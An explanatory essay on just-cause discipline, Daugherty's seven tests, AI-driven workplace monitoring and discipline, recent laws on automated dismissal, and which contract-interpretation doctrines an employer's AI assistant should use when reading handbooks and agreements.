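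Almost all union contracts in the United States and Canada, outside construction and theatre, require just cause, according to the union lawyer Robert Schwartz in Labor Notes. *Just Cause Considerations* (2007), from the training company Lorman, states that most civil service laws do too. Statutes give similar protection to a few other workers, including fast-food workers in New York City and most employees in Montana once they finish probation. Some executives and professors have it in their individual contracts.

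Most other private-sector employees in the United States work at will, although a handbook can give them some of the same protection, as the one at Nora Duldulao's hospital did by promising three warnings. An AI system that helps with discipline must therefore identify which standard covers the employee before recommending anything.

### Daugherty's seven tests

Few contracts define just cause. The best-known attempt to do so is by the Chicago arbitrator Carroll Daugherty. Daugherty (1966), in *Appendix to Arbitrator Daugherty's decision in Enterprise Wire Company*, listed seven questions, and a "no" to any of them normally meant that the employer lacked just cause:

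1. Notice: did the company warn the employee of the possible or probable disciplinary consequences?
2. Reasonable rule: did the rule reasonably relate to running the business in an orderly, efficient and safe way, and to what the company could properly expect of the employee?
3. Investigation: before imposing discipline, did the company try to find out whether the employee had broken the rule?
4. Fair investigation: was that inquiry fair and objective?
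5. Proof: did the manager who judged the case obtain substantial evidence of guilt?
6. Equal treatment: has the company applied its rules and penalties evenhandedly?
7. Penalty: did the punishment reasonably fit the offence and the employee's record?

In his notes, Daugherty allowed the manager who decides a case to act as prosecutor too, but not as a witness. He also wrote that a company may use earlier offences to choose a penalty but never to decide whether the employee committed the latest one.

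John Dunsford, a law professor and past president of the National Academy of Arbitrators, thought Daugherty's list of tests for just cause did more harm than good. Dunsford (1989), in *Arbitral Discretion*, objected to the three tests about the company's investigation, but not to those on notice, equal treatment or proportionate penalties. Daugherty had developed the three tests while reviewing railway cases in which he heard no witnesses, so the railway's own inquiry was the only hearing the worker received. Most other arbitrators hear the witnesses and find the facts themselves.

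Dunsford's main example was a 1964 case in which a foreman saw a machine operator kick and damage a drum, and fired him on the spot. The operator had several warnings and two suspensions, and Daugherty accepted that this record would otherwise have supported dismissal. But he reinstated the operator because nobody had investigated first. He awarded no back pay, which amounted to a four-month suspension. Dunsford also worried that an arbitrator with a fixed list of questions would answer some that neither side had raised and neglect the one they disagreed about.

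Two lawyers replied to him at the same meeting. Donald Cohen, who represented unions, agreed that arbitrators need discretion but thought the tests could help them use it. He suggested three questions: whether the company followed proper procedure, whether the worker committed the offence, and whether it deserved the penalty. Robert Mignin, who represented employers, wanted arbitrators to ask only whether the company had acted in good faith or for legitimate business reasons.

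Dunsford seems to have been right about what arbitrators do. Schwartz cites a 2008 study by the Academy in which only 8.5% of arbitrators used the tests. He adds that Daugherty left out progressive discipline (starting with mild penalties and increasing them if the conduct continues) and mitigating circumstances such as provocation or poor training. But Schwartz goes too far in doubting that any published award has reinstated a worker solely because of a poor investigation. The award in Daugherty's drum case did so, and Mora (2013), in an article on how to prepare for arbitration, describes an employer that never interviewed a man accused of threatening a colleague with a knife and had to take him back for that reason.

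The tests are more useful to an employer that has not yet decided whether to discipline someone. At that stage nobody has heard witnesses or narrowed the issues. Even Dunsford called the investigation standards sound personnel policy. Northern Illinois University gives its managers the tests as a checklist before taking corrective action.

A language model could make the checklist worthless by producing seven plausible answers from a file that contains nothing from the employee. Daugherty warned in 1972 that nobody could feed the facts into a "computer" and get the right decision. An employer that uses AI to complete the checklist should require evidence with each answer, such as the date of the notice or the name of the person who interviewed the worker.

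### Fair notice

A worker has fair notice if she could have known the rule and the likely penalty before she acted. Daugherty required actual communication, spoken or written. An employer that adds a rule to page 60 of an online handbook without telling staff has a weak claim to have communicated it, even if its AI HR assistant could have found the page. A short briefing, or a message that staff have to open, is better evidence of communication.

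Daugherty made an exception for conduct that any worker knows is seriously wrong, such as theft or arriving drunk. That exception helps in judging the man who sent a colleague six messages on a Saturday after she had asked him to stop. He may not have known that a policy about messages "at work" covered weekends, but he knew she wanted him to stop. A warning would probably be fair. Dismissing him for a first offence would be harder to justify, because he could reasonably have read the policy as covering only working hours.

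The rule also has to be clear. The University of California's *Seven Tests of Just Cause* has managers consider whether a rule is straightforward and easy to understand. Some workers will think a ban on "personal phone use" covers only calls and texts, while others will think it forbids taking out a phone to check the time. Detection software needs something it can measure, such as a phone in someone's hand for two seconds. An employer that disciplines people on that basis is enforcing a broader rule than many of them thought they had.

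The employer should publish the definition its software uses, or have reviewers discard any flag that falls outside a fair reading of the published rule. It should also check what its HR assistant has told people. If the assistant told a worker she could look at urgent family messages, the employer can hardly claim she had notice of a complete ban.

Notice of the penalty is separate from notice of the rule. Many policies warn of "discipline, up to and including dismissal", which states the maximum penalty but not the likely one. A guide for union stewards from Teamsters Local 89 includes the question of whether the employee knew both the rule and the penalty that might apply. An employer that intends to issue a written warning for every detected breach should tell its staff.

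### When software starts enforcing an old rule

Suppose a unionised warehouse has 200 workers and a rule against personal phone use on the floor. The penalties are three written warnings, then dismissal. Each worker uses a phone there about once a week, which makes 10,000 breaches in a 50-week year, but supervisors issue only two warnings a year. In March, the company adds camera software that detects 95% of breaches.

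Under the old system, the chance of a warning for any one breach was 1 in 5,000. At 50 breaches a year, a typical worker would have needed about 400 years to reach the fourth detected breach and lose her job. With the software, she would reach it in:

4 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 4.2 weeks

The company has kept the rule's wording but turned a penalty that almost nobody faced into one that most of the workforce could face by April. Its managers saw people using phones every day and did nothing, so workers could reasonably conclude that the company did not care about phone use.

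Daugherty said a lax company could start enforcing its rules strictly if it first told all employees. He classed this as a matter of equal treatment, because otherwise the first people caught would be punished for something their colleagues had done freely for years. It is also just as much a matter of notice. The company should do more than announce that "we are upgrading our cameras." It should give a starting date, explain what the software detects and how many warnings lead to dismissal, and promise not to punish anyone for earlier recordings.

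The company should also reconsider the penalties. Three warnings may have been a reasonable limit when a supervisor had to catch someone in person, since anyone caught four times had probably ignored the rule for years. If the software records breaches on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and the company sends all three warnings on Friday, those breaches should count as one step, because the worker has had no chance to improve after the first warning.

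Announcing that a rule will now be enforced may not be enough in a unionised workplace, where long tolerance of violations can become a binding practice. American employers may also have to bargain with the union before installing cameras. Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras at a brewery without bargaining and disciplined workers for what the recordings showed. A federal appeals court agreed in 2005 that the company should have bargained first, but the National Labor Relations Board later let the discipline stand because the workers had broken the rules. An arbitrator applying just cause might be less willing to uphold discipline based on secret monitoring.

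### What a flag proves

Daugherty required substantial evidence, not certainty. Whether a software flag meets that standard depends on how often the software is wrong and how rare the misconduct is.

Suppose the software in the warehouse examines 10,000 moments a week when someone is holding a small object. The object is a phone in 200 of them, and the software flags 190 of those. It also wrongly flags 196 of the other 9,800, or 2%. The vendor could truthfully advertise the system as 98% accurate, yet only 190 of its 386 flags, or 49%, would be correct.

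Repeated flags do not necessarily make guilt more likely. A worker whose handheld scanner looks like a phone may get a false flag every day. A system that treated the earlier flags as evidence for the latest one would also break Daugherty's rule about past offences. Having someone watch the clips would remove most of these errors. At one minute each, 386 clips would take under six and a half hours a week, a modest amount of time for a company considering dismissals.

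Even an accurate recording can mislead without context. Legal Newsline reports that a Chicago hotel fired an employee for displaying a knife after a colleague said she felt threatened. The arbitrator watched the security footage and saw him take out the knife, smile at her and put it away within about five seconds. The arbitrator thought the employee was playing with the knife and had a "goofy" expression. Managers had also known for some time that the employee carried it and sometimes took it out. The arbitrator replaced the dismissal with a ten-day unpaid suspension, and a federal appeals court upheld the award. Software trained to detect weapons would have correctly identified the knife but could still have led the hotel to the wrong penalty.

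Other measurements have the same weakness. A urine test can detect cannabis long after its effects have worn off. Human Resources Director's *Arbitrator kills cannabis suspension* (2026) reports a Canadian award in which a positive test was not enough to support a suspension.

A score with no explanation is even harder to challenge. Houston's public schools used a private company's formula to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and the company kept the calculations secret. In 2017, a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. That case rested on the constitutional rights of public employees, but Daugherty's notes similarly require that a worker know "with reasonable precision" what she is accused of, a standard that a notice such as "Your conduct risk score is 87" does not meet.

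### Hearing the worker

A manager who watches clips of a worker using her phone won't know why she took it out. Her child's school may have called, or she may have diabetes and use the phone to read a glucose sensor. An AI system can't tell from the footage either, so somebody has to ask her before the company decides whether to discipline her.

An attendance log may not show whether an absent worker was ill or simply didn't want to work. Mondaq's *Non-Culpable Misconduct Does Not Attract Discipline* describes a call-centre worker at British Columbia's ferry company who missed several shifts in 2023 and often failed to call in. The company dismissed him for insubordination. The arbitrator found that a mental disorder had probably made him unable to work, so the absences themselves did not justify discipline. The company could still discipline him for failing to call in and to supply medical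 information, but dismissal was excessive.

The ferry company had asked him about his mental health, and he had denied any symptoms. A hearing does not always bring out the truth, but an employer is even less likely to learn it without one.

A search of workplace messages could go wrong in much the same way. Mondaq's *Distinguishing Between Disciplinable Gossip And Actionable Good Faith Concerns In The Workplace* describes a Saskatchewan case in which a technician privately told a safety representative, and later another colleague, that he suspected a supervisor of using drugs at work. After a brief inquiry, the employer decided the suspicion was wrong and dismissed him for "malicious gossip". The arbitrator reinstated him because he had raised a genuine concern in an appropriate way. A language model reading his messages could easily have identified the accusation, but the case depended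 on his motive and whom he told.

The employer in that case also tried to rely on extra grounds at the hearing, but the arbitrator considered only the reason it had given when it dismissed the employee. Employers will be tempted to have an AI system search years of records for more violations after a dismissal. An arbitrator who considers only the original reason would disregard any violations the search finds.

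When AI drafts disciplinary paperwork, it should first draft questions for the worker and produce a warning letter only after the manager has recorded her answers. If the manager opens the case and finds a finished warning, the meeting with the worker may become a formality. The manager should also see the original clip, not only the system's summary of it. Otherwise the same software supplies the evidence, frames the accusation and proposes the verdict, roles that Daugherty would not let even a human manager combine.

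### Equal treatment and the penalty

AI could help most with consistency. Few managers can remember how colleagues in other departments punished the same offence over the past ten years. A system with good records could list comparable cases, with each worker's length of service and earlier warnings, and show whether a proposed dismissal would be the first for that offence. The union should be able to see the same list, since it may know of cases the records omit.

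Detecting every breach in view of a camera does not guarantee equal treatment. If the warehouse has cameras on the loading floor but none in the offices, the company will punish loaders for something clerks do freely. Managers can also act on some flags and ignore others. Mondaq notes, in an article on a September 2026 labour board ruling, that selective enforcement can help show that an employer's stated reason for disciplining someone involved in protected activity, such as organising a union, is a pretext. Complete detection records would make selective enforcement easier to prove, if the employer keeps the flags it ignored.

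Choosing the penalty calls for more judgment. Mondaq's *Death Threats Do Not Automatically Justify Dismissal* describes a Canadian cleaner with 26 years' service who, upset during a disciplinary process, said of her supervisor, "I will kill him." Her employer believed its "zero tolerance" policy required dismissal. The arbitrator agreed the threat was serious but replaced the dismissal with a four-month unpaid suspension. The cleaner had no history of violence, had spoken on impulse and had apologised. An AI system that applied the policy literally would probably have cited the right section, but it would have made the same mistake as the employer.

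Daugherty thought arbitrators should usually leave leniency to the employer. The National Academy of Arbitrators' *Just cause* proposes that arbitrators have since moved towards judging the fairness of a dismissal for themselves. If so, an employer takes a greater risk when it lets an AI system apply the maximum penalty by default.

There is little experimental evidence on how well language models choose workplace penalties. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a study of whether models' moral judgments are consistent, includes a scenario that compares strict dismissal of a remorseful employee with counselling or progressive discipline, but one scenario can't show how a model would handle a real caseload. *BiasLab* (2026) gave models opposite claims on six workplace topics. The models disagreed with the claims they disfavoured more strongly than they agreed with the opposite claims. None of the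 topics concerned penalties, but the result suggests that a manager who asks only "Is dismissal too harsh?" should also ask "Is dismissal fair?" and compare the answers.

Research on criminal cases gives more reason for caution. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The judges' decisions depended more on whether the defendant was sympathetic than on precedent, while GPT-4o's depended more on precedent. Many people would prefer that in a judge, but an arbitrator is supposed to consider personal circumstances, such as 26 years' service and an apology.

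Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models' decisions could also depend on how a person writes. They asked several models to sentence a hypothetical murderer to life imprisonment or death, based only on an unrelated statement he had made. The models chose death in about 28% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 23% when it was in standard American English. The models were older and the task was artificial, but a worker's written account of an incident also shows a model how the worker writes, so an employer should test whether rewording the account changes the recommended penalty.

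For now, a system could reasonably list the comparable cases and any mitigating facts and leave the choice of penalty to a manager. If the system also recommends a penalty, the manager should record a provisional choice before seeing the recommendation.

### Laws on automated discipline

Many employers already use software to manage staff. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers reported having at least one such tool. Three recent laws show different ways of controlling how employers discipline or dismiss people. This is their position in early October 2026:

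| Law | Whom it protects | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Employees in California, with some exceptions | No discipline or dismissal based solely on an automated system | Signed September 30, 2026; operative July 1, 2027 |
| New York City's fast-food rules | Fast-food workers at large chains, after 30 days | Just cause or a genuine economic reason for dismissal | In force since July 4, 2021 |
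| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms, including the self-employed | A human must decide to suspend or terminate an account | In force since December 2024; national laws due by December 2, 2026 |

Governor Newsom vetoed a wider California bill in October 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

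GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the signed law. If an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system's output to discipline or dismiss someone, a human must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision. The employee may also ask for a meaningful description of their own data.

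National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports chronic absenteeism from timecards. If the reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't act on the report. The article gives the law's starting date as January 1, 2027, but the statute sets it at July 1, so an assistant that relied on the article would give a date six months too early.

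The law leaves some important words undefined, including "primarily". It covers systems that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", which would include the phone detector. It is less clear whether the law covers a chatbot that only drafts a warning after a manager has decided to give one. The employer can't simply rely on the doubt about "primarily". Once someone shows in a legal proceeding that the employer used a system for discipline, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. A union can waive the law for its members, but only in clear terms and in an agreement that itself protects them from algorithmic management.

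The reviewer does not have to speak to the employee or interview witnesses, so a manager could watch the phone clips and approve a dismissal without learning about the glucose sensor. The law also preserves at-will employment, so it does not require a fair reason or a proportionate penalty.

New York City's rules come much closer to Daugherty's tests, though they are not specific to AI. The decision-maker considers whether the worker knew or should have known the rule, and whether the employer trained her, applied the rule consistently, and investigated fairly. Except after an egregious offence, the employer must have used progressive discipline under a written policy it had given her, and it can't count discipline more than a year old. It must explain a dismissal in writing within five days and can't add other reasons later. A federal appeals court upheld the rules in 2024.

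Under the EU directive, a platform must give written reasons by the day a suspension or termination takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The directive does not cover an ordinary office or warehouse employee, but EU data protection law already restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing.

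A human signature may not satisfy that restriction. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts after its software reported signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. A California court could take the same view of a manager who approves 386 phone flags in an hour.

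The warehouse worker's position would therefore depend heavily on where she works and whether she has a union. An arbitrator applying just cause would probably cancel warnings that the company issued without first announcing stricter enforcement. If she worked at will in California after July 2027, the company could dismiss her for the same breaches once a manager had checked the clips. It would have to notify her about the software, but not that it had started enforcing the rule again.

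## Which doctrine suits which document, and whom it protects

Contract law has several doctrines for interpreting a document, so someone has to choose which one an employer's AI system will follow. That choice can decide whether an employee gets what she asks for.

Suppose a non-union employer's handbook gives "a day off in lieu" to employees who "travel for work on a weekend". An employee takes a three-hour flight on Sunday evening to reach a client by Monday morning, then asks the HR assistant for her day off. HR wrote in an unpublished memo, before the handbook came out, that it had full-day trips in mind. It has approved 11 of 14 similar claims. Before accepting the job, the employee read the employer's promise on its recruiting page to give staff their lost weekends back.

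| Doctrine | Result | Fact that drives it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning rule | She gets the day | Sunday is part of the weekend, a flight is travel, and the handbook sets no minimum length | Employee |
| Contextualism, using only what both sides could see | Could go either way | The recruiting page suggests that the day replaces lost time, and she lost only an evening | Employer, slightly |
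| Contextualism, using the memo as well | She gets nothing | HR privately meant full-day trips | Employer |
| Contra proferentem | She gets the day if the words are ambiguous and nothing else settles them | The employer could have written "full-day" | Employee |
| Reasonable expectations | She probably gets the day | The employer advertised that it gives weekends back | Employee |
| Course of performance | She probably gets the day | HR approved 11 of 14 similar claims | Employee |
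| Past practice as a separate obligation | No extra right | There is no union agreement for the practice to become part of | Employer |
| Just cause | Does not decide the leave, but would protect her from punishment for claiming it | Nobody told staff about a minimum length | Employee |

She does well under most of these doctrines, but some of the results are less secure than they look. HR's best argument from the text is that a day "in lieu" replaces something, and she did not lose a day. If a judge thinks that reading is reasonable, the sentence is ambiguous and the plain meaning rule no longer settles the dispute. But HR then risks losing under contra proferentem, because it wrote the phrase.

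The significance of the approvals also depends on why HR refused the other three claims. If HR refused them because the employees filed late, it has approved every valid claim. If it refused them because the flights were short, and the 11 approved trips took most of a day, the record supports HR.

The memo should not count against her, since she had no chance to see it. It may help her, because it shows that HR had thought of the limit and then left it out. The employer could publish the limit now and apply it to later trips, but her flight would still fall under the old wording.

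Suppose a consultancy's standard terms charge clients "a full day's fee" when a consultant "travels for work on a weekend", and its consultant takes the same Sunday flight to visit this employer. If the words are ambiguous, contra proferentem reads them narrowly because the consultancy wrote them. The employer would owe its employee a day off but would not owe the consultancy the fee.

### Matching doctrines to documents

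| Document | Best fit, and why | Poor fit, and why | Whom the best fit protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook benefit | An ordinary employee's reading, then contra proferentem, because the employer chose the words alone | Context from HR's private files, because employees could not see it | Employees |
| Conduct rule | Fair notice, because a worker cannot follow a limit she could not have known about | Contra proferentem, because a colleague may need the rule's protection | The accused worker |
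| Internal procedure | Purpose and context, because a department is organising its own work | Contra proferentem, because the procedure usually promises nothing to anyone | The employer |
| Negotiated vendor contract | Plain meaning, then course of performance, because both companies could have corrected the text | Contra proferentem, because both sides may have written the clause | The side that drafted or kept records more carefully |
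| Standard vendor terms | Course of performance, then contra proferentem, because the vendor wrote the form and its later conduct may explain it | The strong form of reasonable expectations, because few courts use it outside insurance | Usually the customer |
| Collective agreement | The text, then past practice and bargaining history, because both sides shaped them | Contra proferentem, because there is usually no single drafter | Whichever side the settled practice favours |

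These are starting points. A single page of a handbook can contain a benefit, a conduct rule and a procedure, so an AI system should choose a doctrine for each clause.

In *The Choice Theory of Contracts* (2017), which Ghodoosi and Kastner cite, Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller argued for different legal tools for different types of contract. Ghodoosi and Kastner's own study of California cases, however, found signs that judges develop a doctrine for one kind of contract and then apply it unpredictably to others. Most of the parties were individuals, but corporations had an outsized influence on the law. A language model that learned contract law from such cases might therefore read a policy on employees' days off using a rule suited to contracts between companies, so there is good reason to specify the method instead of leaving it to the model.

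### Answering, granting and punishing

The meaning of a sentence should not change with the task, but some tasks require more certainty than others.

When the employee only asks a question, the assistant can give both readings with almost no downside. It could tell her that the handbook sets no minimum trip length, and that HR has approved most similar claims but may argue that a short flight doesn't count. If she asks on Friday, she can decide whether to fly on Sunday evening or ask the client for a later meeting.

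Granting or refusing the day requires a decision. Let w be the harm of acting wrongly and m the harm of wrongly failing to act. If p is the probability that the reading behind the action is correct, acting causes less expected harm when:

p > w ÷ (w + m)

If a wrong grant costs the employer $300 and a wrong refusal costs the employee $300, the assistant should grant the day whenever her reading is more likely than not to be correct. If HR wants to dismiss her for making a false claim, and a wrongful dismissal would cost her $30,000 while wrongly keeping her would cost the employer $1,500, HR should be about 95% sure that the claim was false (30,000 ÷ 31,500). HR could not come close to that with an unpublished limit and 11 approvals.

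The formula treats a dollar as equally important to both sides, although $300 usually matters more to an employee than to a company. It also needs a realistic value for p, and a model's own confidence is a poor estimate because Purushothama and colleagues found that rewording a question could change a model's judgment. The formula is more useful for deciding which actions an assistant may take alone. An employer might let the assistant grant a single day off, but not use a disputed reading to refuse a claim, and never impose a penalty.

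### Three ways to prescribe a method

Researchers have begun to treat the method of interpretation as a design choice. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey work on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. One decision they list for developers is whether a system should apply legal rules by their text or their purpose. They suggest several places to build in legal methods, including training and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). Changing the system prompt is usually much cheaper than retraining.

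In one example from Kolt and colleagues, someone asks an AI system to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts, and its system prompt contains only the vague instruction to "respect privacy". They would have the system compare similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose. They propose testing whether the system really uses these methods, training it on examples of legal reasoning, and requiring it to justify its interpretation. This is a research programme rather than a tested product, and they doubt that current systems can reason well from broad principles such as fairness.

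A fixed order of doctrines is the easiest method to check. An assistant might consider the text, then how HR has applied it, then what an ordinary employee would expect, and finally contra proferentem. If it stopped at the first clear answer, it would probably grant the day for the Sunday flight on the text alone. But if the employer put the drafter's purpose first and let the assistant use the memo to identify that purpose, the employee would be denied the day under the same handbook.

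Young (2025), in *Is AI Alignment Missing an Interpretive Layer?*, proposed a similar hierarchy. A model would start with broad principles for its field, then apply the field's norms, then consult a shared dictionary of important terms. Separate software would stop the model from continuing unless it had followed the hierarchy. To limit overhead, this software would run only at set triggers, such as when the model is about to make a significant decision. Young presented the idea as untested, and moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected the post for insufficient quality.

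The proposal still shows that whoever writes the dictionary would have power over how the policy is read. If HR wrote it and defined "travel" as "a journey of at least six hours", the unpublished memo would in effect become the rule. The separate software could confirm that the model had consulted the dictionary, but not that the definition was fair. Employees would need to see the dictionary before they travelled, as they would any other limit on the benefit.

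Each type of clause could have its own default instead of one order for all of them. The assistant would read a leave benefit as an ordinary employee would, and a negotiated payment clause more strictly by its text. The main risk is misclassifying a clause. If the assistant treated the travel sentence as an internal procedure, it would look for HR's purpose and might refuse the claim. The employer should therefore label its clauses in advance and let employees see the labels.

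A third approach is to apply the relevant doctrines separately and refer the request to a person when they give different answers. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives a good reason for this. A judge usually considers several plausible meanings and publishes reasons that others can criticise or appeal, whereas asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes there is one correct answer. Kolt and colleagues also note that human agents sometimes have a legal duty to ask the person they work for to clarify an instruction.

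Referral need not take much time. If an employer receives 1,000 requests a month and the doctrines disagree on 5% of them, reviewing those 50 requests at 20 minutes each takes less than 17 hours. But the employee with the Sunday flight might do worse under referral, because the reviewer could be the person who wrote the memo. The employer could reduce this problem by sending the reviewer both readings with the evidence for each, and by granting small benefits automatically if nobody replies within five working days.

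The most sensible arrangement for the travel policy combines defaults with referral. The assistant should approve the day under the default for benefits, since a mistake would cost little. It should refer the claim to a person only if it would otherwise refuse it, and that person should not be able to rely on the memo.

### Does a prescribed method change the outcome?

There is some evidence that the choice of method changes outcomes, so it may matter for more than consistency.

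*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* also measured how often an instruction on how to read a rule reversed a model's original judgment of a chatbot's reply when the rule and the reply stayed the same. Several instructions, including those to read a rule broadly or narrowly, often reversed judgments in all five models, and Gemma 2 was especially sensitive.

Even without an instruction about which method to use, the models usually preferred broad readings. An employer that prescribes no method is therefore still using one, without knowing what it is.

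No method worked best for every rule. The omitted-case canon says that a reader should not add anything the text leaves out. An instruction based on this canon reduced disagreement, on balance, about the rule against making assumptions about the user, but increased it about the rule on humanity's benefit. This supports choosing a method for each clause, though the evidence comes from tests on only five rules.

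More recent models also respond to a description of how someone reads the law. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. The models were asked how a particular justice would answer the main question in each case. They did not see the justice's name, but in one version they received a profile, based on the justice's earlier opinions, of 14 tendencies, such as whether the justice preferred text to purpose or strict rules to practical consequences.

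| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the majority's author | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Answers matching the dissent's author | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Without a profile, the models mostly gave the answer the Court had reached. Random changes to those answers would have left overall accuracy at 50%, so the improvement shows that the profiles moved the models in the right direction. The gain ranged from 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 21.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so an employer should not assume that a method that works in one model will work in another.

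The result is only indirect evidence about workplace policies, because the models were predicting what a judge would do, not applying a method to a new document. One of the 14 tendencies was close to political ideology, although removing it still left a gain of about ten points. The models may also have memorized some of the cases during training. Even with a profile, they gave the wrong answer for most of the dissenting justices, so describing a method to a model does not ensure that the model will follow it.

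An employer should test its chosen instruction before using it. It could run 100 old claims with and without the instruction, then have people examine every claim where the result changed.

### Who should choose?

The employer has a strong practical claim to choose the method. It knows its documents, pays for the system, and may be liable for wrong answers. It can also change the system prompt quickly when a method produces bad results. But it also wrote the handbook, so it would be choosing how to resolve doubts about its own words. Employees usually cannot see the system prompt. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers and others who study these systems to have access to the prompts companies actually use, with trade secrets removed if necessary. Employees have an even better reason to see the part of the prompt that affects their leave.

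An AI developer such as OpenAI has no direct interest in one company's travel policy. It could set the same default for thousands of workplaces and test it more thoroughly than any one employer could. However, its customers are employers, and it cannot know whether a sentence came from a template or from months of bargaining. Kolt and colleagues also criticise developers' rules for their models as often opaque and lacking public input. A developer is better placed to set a minimum standard, such as that a model must not hide a reasonable reading from the person who asks, than to choose the doctrine for every clause.

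Where there is a union, bargaining would give employees a direct part in the choice. The employer and the union could agree on what evidence the assistant may use and who reviews its refusals, much as they agree on an arbitrator. They could also test the system on old grievances before accepting it. But many workplaces have no union. Where there is one, it might accept a stricter reading of travel claims in return for higher pay, which would disappoint the few employees who travel every weekend. That may still be a fair bargain, since employees have some say in what the union gives up.

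Law can protect people who have no bargaining power. Kolt and colleagues argue that, at least in democracies, legal rules come from more open and accountable processes than a company's instructions to its AI. But an employer's travel policy does not become more legitimate when an AI reads it with a judge's methods. Legislatures also act slowly, and American courts disagree about several of these doctrines. A statute that required one method everywhere would probably be wrong for some documents.

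Who should decide how an AI system reads a policy depends on the task. The law should set minimum protections for penalties, where mistakes do the most harm, and require employers to disclose the method their system uses. Employers and unions should choose the method together for collective agreements. For ordinary handbook benefits, the employer can reasonably choose the method, as long as it publishes it before a dispute arises and applies it to everyone.

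### Will employers buy a tool that reads against them?

An employer could object that it has no reason to pay for an assistant that resolves doubts in its employees' favour. Many companies might instead choose a competitor's tool that always took the employer's side. They might also go back to having HR staff answer questions, which would not necessarily give employees fairer answers.

Kolt and colleagues discuss a general version of this objection, that making AI systems follow the law could impose an "alignment tax", meaning extra burdens that other systems avoid. They suggest it could instead work like a subsidy, because a system that reliably follows the law may reduce its owner's legal liability and be more useful in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and finance. This benefit is probably smaller in a dispute over one day of leave, since few employees would sue.

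The objection is therefore partly right. As in the career-break example, an employer that expects few challenges can save money with an assistant that always interprets policies in the employer's favor, and competition among software firms would not correct that.

But an employer does not have to buy a tool that reads every document in employees' favour. The defaults in the table favour the employer on internal procedures and often on vendors' standard terms. The employer can also end most of its losses on the travel benefit by adding "for at least six hours" to the sentence, and employees would then know the limit before they booked.

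Employers might accept a duty to disclose more readily than a duty to grant. An assistant could tell the employee that HR reads the policy as covering only full-day trips, that the handbook doesn't contain that limit, and that she can ask for a review. Some employers would still prefer a tool that told her less, and a law or union agreement would have to require them to disclose this.
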